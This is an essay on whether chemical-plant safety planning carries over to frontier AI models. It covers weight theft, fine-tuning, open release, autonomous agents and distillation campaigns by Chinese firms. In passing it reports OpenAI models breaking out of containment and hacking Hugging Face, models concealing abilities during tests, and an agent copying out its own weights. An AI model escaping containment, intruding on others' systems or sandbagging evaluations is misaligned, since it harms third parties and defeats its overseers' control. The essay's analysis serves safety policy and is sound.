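# Safety plans for AI models whose hazards leave the developer's control

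## What site-bound safety plans assume, and what AI safety frameworks take from them

In the chemical industry and others that handle large hazards, each hazardous installation has an operator, the person or firm that runs it and is legally responsible for its safety. The law requires the operator to write a plan for preventing major accidents and responding to them. Each plan covers the hazards of one installation, the barriers that contain them, and the emergency response. Such a plan is site-bound because everything in it refers to a place the operator controls.

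Since 2023, companies that develop the most capable AI models have published safety plans that borrow much from older industries. It is less clear whether what they borrow works for AI. Customers can misuse an AI model from anywhere with a network connection, a thief can copy it, anyone who holds a copy can modify it, and a model that operates software on its own can act on other people's computer systems. None of this is true of a tank of chlorine, so the tank is a useful example of what a site-bound plan relies on.

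### Safety plans for chemical sites

The main European law is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). It is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town contaminated in 1976 by a dioxin cloud from a nearby chemical plant. It applies to establishments that hold dangerous substances above quantities listed in an annex, which gives two thresholds for each substance. For technical-grade ammonium nitrate, these are 350 tonnes and 2,500 tonnes, counted across the whole establishment. A site above the first threshold is in the lower tier, and one above the second is in the upper tier, which has stricter duties.

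Every operator under the directive must notify the authorities of its site and write a major-accident prevention policy, according to *The Seveso Directive 2012/18/EU* (2019), a guide from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. Upper-tier operators must also produce an internal emergency plan and a safety report. In the report, they must demonstrate that they built adequate safety and reliability into the design, construction, operation and maintenance of everything on the site that could contribute to a major accident. They must also give the authorities enough information to decide what can be built nearby.

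Under Article 12, the operator draws up the internal emergency plan for measures inside the establishment. The operator also passes information to the authority, which draws up the external plan for measures outside. The operator knows what is in the tanks, while the authority has the fire engines and the power to close roads.

The American counterpart is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program, whose rules are in Part 68 of Title 40 of the federal regulations. An operator that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance must assess the hazard, run a prevention programme and send the EPA a risk management plan. A prevention programme consists mostly of routine safety management. For processes in the middle of the Risk Management Program's three levels, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011) had sections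 on safety information, hazard review, operating procedures, training, maintenance, compliance audits and incident investigation.

EPA expanded this American programme in a final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), and has proposed cutting it back in a rule with the same main title (2026). In an August 2026 note, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the law firm Spencer Fane expected the final version later that year.

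### The worst case for a chlorine tank

The hazard assessment is the clearest example in the American programme of how a site-bound plan works, because EPA prescribes nearly every input. The method below comes from EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009).

Take a tank that holds 50,000 pounds of chlorine (about 23 tonnes), liquefied under pressure. The operator does not have to work out what might break the tank, or how likely that is. It must simply assume that the largest vessel fails and that all the gas escapes at ground level within ten minutes. The release rate is therefore

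50,000 pounds ÷ 10 minutes = 5,000 pounds per minute.

The rule prescribes a wind of 1.5 metres per second and a very stable atmosphere, as on a still, clear night. These conditions increase the danger to people nearby because the cloud drifts slowly and mixes little with the air above it. The operator then looks up the distance at which the concentration falls to the toxic endpoint, a level in air that the rule sets for each substance. For a release of 5,000 pounds per minute, EPA's chlorine table gives 14 miles over open country and 7.0 miles where buildings or trees obstruct the flow.

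How far the gas travels depends heavily on the barriers around the tank and on the weather, as other entries in EPA's tables and worked examples show.

| Release from the 50,000-pound tank | Rate (pounds per minute) | Open country (miles) | Obstructed terrain (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, tank under pressure | 5,000 | 14 | 7.0 |
| Worst case, chlorine kept liquid by cold alone, in a 275-square-foot dike | 73 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
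| Same rate as the first row, in more typical weather | 5,000 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Smaller leak, such as from a split hose, in more typical weather | 500 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The operator then draws a circle of that radius around the tank and counts the people who live inside it. Census data are good enough for this count. A 14-mile radius encloses about 616 square miles, so if the density were 100 people per square mile, the operator would report 62,000 residents, since EPA asks for two significant digits. The operator must also report whether the circle contains schools, hospitals, prisons, parks or workplaces. If the circle contains nobody to protect, the process may qualify for the lightest of the three programme levels, which requires no more modelling. Otherwise the operator must also analyse at least one milder and more likely accident.

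The milder accident matters more for deciding whom to warn. The worst-case circle determines who is counted as exposed on paper, but EPA urges communities not to base emergency plans on it, because the assumed conditions rarely occur together and modelling is very coarse beyond about 6 to 10 miles. Estimates differ even at shorter distances. For a release of ethylene oxide, EPA's table gives 3.6 miles, while two other models give 2.2 and 2.7. The one-mile circle for a split hose is a better basis for planning sirens and evacuation routes. At the same made-up population density, it contains about 310 people, whose addresses a planner could have on file before an accident.

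### Four assumptions

The exercise depends on facts about the tank so ordinary that nobody states them.

The operator possesses the hazard until it leaks. While the chlorine is in the tank, the operator can drain it, move it, store less of it or repair a valve. EPA even lets the operator count written limits on how full a tank may be when calculating the worst case. Outsiders cannot make the chlorine more poisonous or remove the valve without breaking in. Because the operator has this control, it makes sense to put the whole legal duty on one firm.

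Site-bound plans also assume a boundary between inside and outside, as in Seveso III's split between internal and external plans. Engineers can strengthen that boundary. In the table's second row, a dike around a refrigerated tank cuts the worst-case distance from 14 miles to 1.8, because the spilled liquid forms a small pool and boils off slowly. At 73 pounds per minute, the tank's contents would take more than eleven hours to evaporate, which leaves time to respond.

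The harm also weakens with distance and time. Wind and turbulence dilute the gas until it is harmless, and the release ends once the tank is empty. The quantity on site therefore caps the damage, and gas escaping ten times as fast reaches only about three times as far. In EPA's worst-case table for open country, chlorine escaping at 5 pounds per minute reaches half a mile, at 50 pounds 1.5 miles, at 500 pounds 4.7 miles, and at 5,000 pounds 14 miles.

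Finally, the planner can identify the people at risk in advance, because they live, work or go to school near the tank. The authority can tell them what to do when the siren sounds and can limit their number through land-use planning.

All four assumptions hold well enough for a tank that real accidents mostly stay within what the planners foresaw, or at least within the region they described. The assumptions also depend on one another. A planner can list the neighbours only because the gas thins out as it spreads, and it spreads from a known point only because the operator kept it in one place.

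### Weights, hosting and safeguards

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its model weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on text and other data. After training, the weights are stored as files. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. People in the field call the most capable models of the day frontier models.

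Developers offer models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control; users send requests and get answers back, but never receive the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Some companies offer both kinds.

A finished model can still be changed by fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on far less data than the original training took. Fine-tuning can add abilities or remove safeguards. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. A person can do this without access to the other model's weights.

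Safeguards are measures a developer takes to stop harmful use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A classifier, which is a smaller AI system, checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers can also monitor user accounts for suspicious patterns. None of these safeguards is perfect, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past them.

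What happens to a safeguard when a model is copied depends on where the safeguard is located. Refusal training changes the weights, so every copy includes it, but whoever holds a copy can train it away. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a stolen or downloaded copy doesn't include them.

A developer that hosts a model possesses the hazard and has a boundary of sorts, although its business depends on letting outsiders send inputs and receive outputs across it. A developer that has published its weights has neither possession nor a boundary. The third assumption is doubtful in both cases. Gas from the chlorine tank is weaker at 10 miles than at one, but every copy of a model's weights is equally capable, wherever and whenever someone has the hardware to run it. Because a model has no release rate, planners cannot look up a radius for the affected area or use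 census tracts to identify who lives there.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published its policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

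Most of these frameworks follow the same chain of reasoning. The developer begins with a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe. Common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The developer then derives a capability threshold from the threat model, the level of ability at which that path becomes feasible, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have stronger protections in place or stop.

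Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, towards making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to having safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys such a model. A model counts as "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For these models, the safeguards must be in place during development too.

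METR identified nine common elements across twelve policies. All twelve included measures against misuse of deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and a commitment to a schedule of evaluations each appeared in nine. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to testing that draws out a model's full abilities, and a weaker test can make a dangerous model look safe. These counts are for the late 2025 versions and may change as companies revise their policies.

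AI safety frameworks clearly borrow from the chemical industry. Developers identify hazards, match barriers to them, set conditions for shutting down and make someone accountable. Two elements of the frameworks are containment in nearly the same sense as at a chemical plant. Weight security keeps the model in the developer's possession, and safeguards on a deployed model control how users access it.

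Two parts of the chemical regime have no counterpart among METR's nine elements. One is the external emergency plan, in which a public authority sets out how to respond to harm beyond the site. The other is a worst-case scenario based on assumptions the regulator sets. EPA specifies a ten-minute release, the weather and the toxic endpoint, so two operators with the same tank on the same terrain get the same answer from its tables. An AI developer chooses its own threat models, thresholds and tests. Some of this is unavoidable, since there is no equivalent of a dispersion table for misuse of a language model, but outsiders have little to check the developer's answer against.

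### How the frameworks score, and the laws that rest on them

The most detailed attempt at such a check comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

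The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54%, so imitation cannot yet close about half of the distance to full marks. Companies have the most to gain from copying each other in governance, where the median was 20% and matching the best practice would have earned 75%. In risk analysis, the median was 17% and matching the best practice would have earned only 39%, possibly because nobody has developed the methods.

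Several of the gaps stand out when compared with the chemical rules. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, whereas EPA's toxic endpoint is a number. Most companies scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most also avoided firm commitments on large decisions such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

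Stelling and colleagues give several reasons to treat their percentages with caution. They scored what companies had written down, which may not match what the companies do. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. They also grant that low scores may be natural in a field this young, compared with industries that have decades of practice. The criteria come largely from a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, also a co-author of the assessment, so readers who doubt those criteria will not find independent ones here. The ranking and the list of gaps seem more reliable than any single percentage.

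Because of where they come from, the assessment's risk treatment criteria also cover only what a developer does with a model it still holds: containment measures against theft or a model's escape, deployment measures against misuse, and evidence of safety where those two are not enough. A framework could score well on all of them and still offer little protection once the weights are on someone else's computer.

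The paper gives reasons to doubt that AI developers can learn from accidents as older industries did. Some of the harms could be irreversible or global, abilities may improve faster than safeguards, and a model might conceal its abilities during tests. The paper concludes that current frameworks are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

Outsiders have nevertheless begun to use them that way. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, places a similar duty on large developers. The EU AI Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A provider can show that it meets them by signing the Act's Code of Practice, whose detailed commitments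 include supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office.

The Code partly resembles the chemical rules, which prescribe inputs. Its signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but they choose the tiers themselves. SB 53 instead requires a developer to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised only to consider a pause has not obviously broken its framework if it considers one and then carries on.

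## Ways an AI model leaves its developer's control

An AI model can leave its developer's control in six ways. A customer can misuse it while it runs on the developer's servers. Someone else can fine-tune it. The developer can publish its weights, or someone can steal them. The model can act on other people's computers when it runs as an agent, a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Finally, someone can use distillation to copy the model's abilities into another model without obtaining its weights.

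The developer's remaining options depend on who holds the model that causes the harm. A developer might be able to see how people use that model, block a request, change the model, shut off access to it, and delete copies.

| Route | Who holds the model | See use | Block a request | Change the model | Shut off access | Delete copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | Developer or cloud partner | Mostly | If detected | Yes | Yes, but users can return | Yes |
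| Fine-tuning on the developer's service | Developer or cloud partner | Mostly | If detected | Yes | Yes, but users can return | Yes |
| Fine-tuning of a downloaded copy | Whoever altered it | No | No | No | No | No |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads it | No | No | Only by offering a new version | No | No |
| Theft of weights | Thief, and anyone the thief supplies | No | No | No | No | No |
| Autonomous action | Developer, unless the agent copies the weights out | Yes, perhaps late | If detected | Yes | Yes | Only on its own systems |
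| Distillation | A rival, who holds a new model | Only while the rival collects answers | Only while the rival collects answers | No | Only while the rival collects answers | No |

### What the developer can still do

A developer that hosts its model keeps all five powers, but it can use them well only if it knows who is sending requests and why. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes intruders who stole a company's API keys, the credentials that let software send requests to a hosted model. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Another account turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

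Even when a developer can read a request, it may not be able to tell the request's purpose. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to work on toxins, and the company's biological classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, though the researchers still have the answers they had already received. It concluded that a developer also has to verify who such users are.

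Fine-tuning takes two rows because the developer's control depends on whose computers do the training. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and runs the altered version without handing over the weights. The developer can inspect the examples, test the altered version and withdraw it. If a modifier (a person or firm that changes a model made by someone else) works on a downloaded copy, the developer may never learn that the altered version exists.

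A developer that releases a model openly deliberately gives up the power to withdraw or correct every copy and to cut off abusive users. It can remove the file from its own website and offer a corrected version, but people who have the old version can keep using it. If the developer also hosts the model, it can ban abusive users from that service, but they can download a copy and carry on.

A stolen copy of a model is equally beyond the developer's control, although at first only one party may hold it, and police and courts can act against anyone they find using it. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so theft is difficult but possible. She adds that the thief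 gets the model's abilities without needing the research team or the months of work, and can build on them.

When an agent acts on outside systems, the developer usually still holds the weights and the machines that run them, so it can stop the agent once it notices. However, this does not undo what the agent did to other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside machine, the developer would be in the same position as if the weights had been stolen.

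In distillation, a rival trains its own model on answers collected from the developer's model. The developer still controls its own model and can use that control while the rival is collecting answers, but it has no control over the model the rival trains.

### Why copies defeat a site-bound plan

Copying a model costs very little compared with making one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). If each number takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a copy would take

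2.8 trillion bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 22,400 seconds,

or a little over six hours. Toner puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and whoever makes the copy pays none of it.

Running a model this large is expensive because it needs far more fast memory than a home computer has. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot had to stop registering new users a few days after launch because it lacked computing power. Hardware therefore limits how much anyone can do with a copy at one time, but someone with a copy can rent more hardware or keep the file until prices fall.

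The four assumptions behind the chlorine plan fail one after another once a copy of the model exists. An operator can discover a chlorine theft by weighing the tank. Copying a model leaves the original in place and working, so the developer can't detect the theft by checking the original. Keeping the original also gives the developer no control over the copy.

A dike around a tank is useful even if it is imperfect, because catching 99% of a spill leaves much less to harm anyone. But if a developer stops 99 of 100 attempts to steal its model's weights, the thief who succeeds still gets all the weights and can make copies for any number of buyers.

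A copy of a model remains just as capable however far it travels, unlike a gas cloud, which thins as it spreads. The copy becomes less dangerous over time only as people fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

Even with a hosted model, a planner can't list the people at risk in advance. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps aimed at American users. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio's fictional daters talked to at least 25,000 people, whom a planner could not have identified by drawing a hazard zone on a map.

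### What American developers and officials say about distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Toner points out that Google made its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic consider it a breach of their terms of service when competitors distil their models.

Suspicion of Chinese developers goes back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI complained to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's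 campaign and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation. They called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

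Anthropic published the most detailed figures in its September report. It attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare, assuming the three-month counts cover all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
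| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts measure traffic, only some of which became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' output, and saved at least part of the material for training. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it already had. Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts because the evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

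The same report shows that access is hard to shut off. At the peak of its activity, Alibaba ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which should stand out. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 forwarded requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day, which is about what an ordinary customer might send. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications.

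Anthropic has since made Claude's answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, and suspicious accounts may have to verify their identity. New accounts can also no longer rewrite earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, a change that Anthropic warned might require customers to adjust some of their software. In October it said that early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. This is the company's own figure and does not cover transcripts bought elsewhere. If the figure holds up, partial barriers are more useful against distillation than against theft, because blocking most of the data should reduce what the rival gains.

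### What the accused replied, and what nobody has measured

The Chinese government rejected the allegations. Its embassy called the White House claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April, and its commerce ministry later called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound". China also promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

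DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations when CNN covered them in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), and Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who described distillation as a standard industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

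Some objections came from outside China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that American developers have also been accused of training on other people's data without permission. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter asking policymakers to act against unlawful extraction without broadly restricting distillation, according to Caixin (2026). Several of these companies have a commercial interest in open models or in selling chips. Anthropic also has interests, since it competes with the companies it accused and used the February allegations to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

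Large-scale collection of answers probably took place, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported it on their own services. Toner called the evidence strong. It is less clear how much the collection improved the Chinese models. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot copy an entire model, but that it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, mostly by supplying training data. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' use of the word "core".

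Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. On July 22, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers replied that the claim lacked evidence. ASCII.jp reported doubts about the timing, because by its dates Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 appeared.

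Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that Moonshot's K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This is evidence that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model the text came from, whether Moonshot collected it deliberately, or how much it improved K3.

Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can significantly improve coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which suggests that the gain could be large. But a developer also needs chips and engineers. Transformer reported that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors, in remarks that leaked in July, that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. To measure what Claude contributed to K3, someone would have to train K3 again without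 Claude's answers and compare the two models. Only Moonshot has the data and methods to do that.

A safety plan has to cover distillation even if the gain is moderate, because the new model, like a stolen copy, lacks the original's classifiers and account monitoring. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. Blocking dangerous topics is therefore not enough to stop others from copying dangerous abilities. One developer's barriers may also just divert the collection to other models. Zhipu gave up on Fable's cyber abilities and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. When a company such as Moonshot publishes its new model's weights, anyone who can run the model gets whatever abilities it gained from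 a hosted model.

### Chemicals leave the site too

The contrast between chemicals and AI is less sharp than the chlorine tank suggests, because hazardous chemicals also leave the plant. Plants sell them and ship them by road and rail, customers store them on their own premises, and thieves steal them. Seveso III was never meant to cover all of this, and it expressly excludes transport outside the establishment.

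Different laws apply to a hazardous substance as it moves. A warehouse with enough ammonium nitrate is subject to Seveso III. Once the ammonium nitrate is on a lorry, the carrier must follow the rules for transporting dangerous goods. When a shop offers it for sale, EU rules on explosives precursors restrict what members of the public can buy. The operator, the carrier and the seller each take on duties roughly when they take charge of the hazard.

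The best legal comparison for an AI model depends on how it left. The law on hazardous sites is still a fair guide for hosted models and agents, because the developer has possession and can intervene. A published model is more like a product on sale, and stolen weights are more like stolen hazardous material. Distillation resembles a competitor's attempt to reproduce a product, and the law on it is unsettled. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data might count as taking a trade secret. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

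Laws on products and materials rely on quantities. A fertiliser company that sells ten tonnes knows there are ten tonnes to trace, farmers use up what they buy, and a thief with one tonne cannot turn it into a thousand. Purchase limits and stock checks depend on these facts. Copying undermines such controls for a model file, because using the file does not consume it and anyone who has it can make more copies without the developer knowing.

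Under nuclear law, operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator failed to take adequate security measures, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). *Catastrophic Liability* argues that AI companies should similarly stay responsible for harm from their systems, even when other people misuse them. This works well for stolen weights, since a court can ask whether the developer protected them adequately. The argument needs a further step for published weights, because the developer released them deliberately and a court would have to ask whether it should have released them at all.

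## Security plans against theft, from hazardous materials to model weights

A court needs a standard to decide whether a developer protected its model weights adequately. Governments have written such standards for dangerous chemicals, nuclear material, radioactive sources and germs that could be used as weapons. Each set of rules requires whoever holds the material to plan against theft as well as accidents. Planning against theft is different because a thief looks for the weakest point in the operator's defences, while an accidental hazard such as corrosion in a valve does not respond to them.

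### The American chemical programme and its lapse

From 2007 to 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The programme first screened facilities by requiring any that acquired a listed chemical above a threshold quantity to report it within 60 days (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Which holdings counted towards the threshold depended on how an attacker might use the chemical. For a toxic gas that attackers could release on site, the facility added up the contents of its tanks. A chemical that someone might steal to make a weapon counted only if it was in transport packaging, presumably because a thief could carry it away. For certain chemical weapons agents, the threshold was 100 grams in total.

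DHS then decided which facilities were high-risk and sorted them into four tiers. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities were high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Each high-risk facility had 90 days to submit a vulnerability assessment covering its critical assets, possible attackers inside and outside the company, weaknesses and existing countermeasures. Once DHS asked for a site security plan, the facility had 120 days to write one that dealt with every weakness and met 18 performance standards.

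The standards covered the perimeter, access, shipping, theft, sabotage, computer systems, training, background checks and record-keeping, among other things. They specified the results required and let each facility choose its equipment. DHS could reject a plan for failing a standard, but not for lacking a particular measure such as a fence. An inspector visited before DHS approved the plan, and inspectors were supposed to return every two years. A facility that disobeyed an order to fix a problem risked a fine of up to $41,093 a day or an order to close.

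The fourth standard required a facility to "deter, detect, and delay" an attack, so that somebody had time to respond between detection and the attacker's success. If guards need ten minutes to arrive, a fence that takes two minutes to cut gives them too little time. A strong vault with no alarm delays a thief, but nobody knows to respond.

Staff vetting was the part that companies could not do alone. An employer can check a person's identity, criminal record and right to work, but only the government can search its terrorist watchlist. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS in charge of CFATS, therefore vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or about one in 38,000. The vetting cost CISA about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the vetting achieved, because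 a person on the watchlist was not necessarily planning an attack, and the checks may have deterred others from applying.

The legal authority for CFATS expired on July 28, 2023, because Congress did not renew it. The House voted 409–1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023). Four months after the expiry, CISA estimated that about 36,000 workers had gone unvetted and 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*).

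The CFATS programme had not returned by September 2026, when GAO reported. Owners now decide how much security their sites need. CISA still offers voluntary help, but it has cut most on-site assessments, and its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. The president's budget for 2026 proposed cutting the programme's $40.0 million and 178 posts (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks. DHS disagreed, pointing out that it had lost the legal framework under which CFATS worked.

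Nobody has measured how much the lapse weakened security. CISA made no assessment, and GAO found the old inspection data too unreliable to use. Before the lapse, inspectors found unmonitored intrusion alarms, badly labelled chemicals and missing background checks at some sites, even though the sites expected to be inspected. It seems unlikely that those sites have improved without inspections.

### Nuclear material, radioactive sources and germs

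The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than CFATS did by telling its licensees what attackers to expect. It describes these adversaries in general terms in a design basis threat, and requires each licensee's protection to defeat them "with high assurance". The idea has been in the NRC's rules since 1979. One design basis threat covers sabotage and another covers theft.

The theft version is in the *Purpose and scope* section of the Code of Federal Regulations' rules on physical protection, as of July 2026. The licensee must assume a violent assault, a stealthy entry or a deception by well-trained people who are willing to die. They may come in several groups through several entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. They have help from an insider who knows the plant and might disable alarms or join the fighting. The licensee must also plan for an insider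 threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyberattack. The public text does not include the number of attackers to expect.

A site has to hold enough material before the theft threat applies. The threshold is a "formula quantity" of 5,000 grams, which FindLaw reproduces from the rules:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium).

The formula multiplies the grams of plutonium by 2.5 because a bomb needs less plutonium than uranium-235. Two kilograms of plutonium are therefore enough on their own to reach the threshold of 5,000, compared with five kilograms of uranium-235.

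With a design basis threat, the regulator specifies the threat a licensee must plan for, so the licensee can't assume a thief who is easy to stop. EPA's ten-minute chlorine release plays the same part in safety planning. The weakness is that the regulator's assumptions also become outdated. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added requirements to its general rules similar to those it had imposed by order in 2003 (NRC 2007). In June 2026 it proposed another overhaul, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC 2026), which would replace many prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones. In the NRC's announcement, its chairman said the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

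The commission issued Part 37 of the same regulations in 2013 to cover less dangerous radioactive material. Part 37 applies to 16 listed materials in quantities large enough to be a serious risk, according to NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), which proposes revising it. Under NRC's *10 CFR Part 37*, people may handle this material without an escort only if they have completed the required training and the licensee, after a background investigation, has judged them trustworthy and reliable.

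American rules for select agents, the germs and toxins that the government considers most dangerous, follow much the same pattern. A laboratory must register and write a security plan, and the FBI checks people before they get access. Germs are harder to keep count of than metals because they grow. Somebody could take a trace from one vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials in the inventory, which makes germs the closest of these materials to a model file.

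### The same steps for model weights

These programmes share seven steps, and each has some equivalent for weights.

| Step | Hazardous material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | By substance and quantity | By what the model can do in tests |
| Define the adversary | The regulator does it for nuclear material | The developer mostly does it |
| Vet people | Background checks, sometimes with government records | Background checks by the employer |
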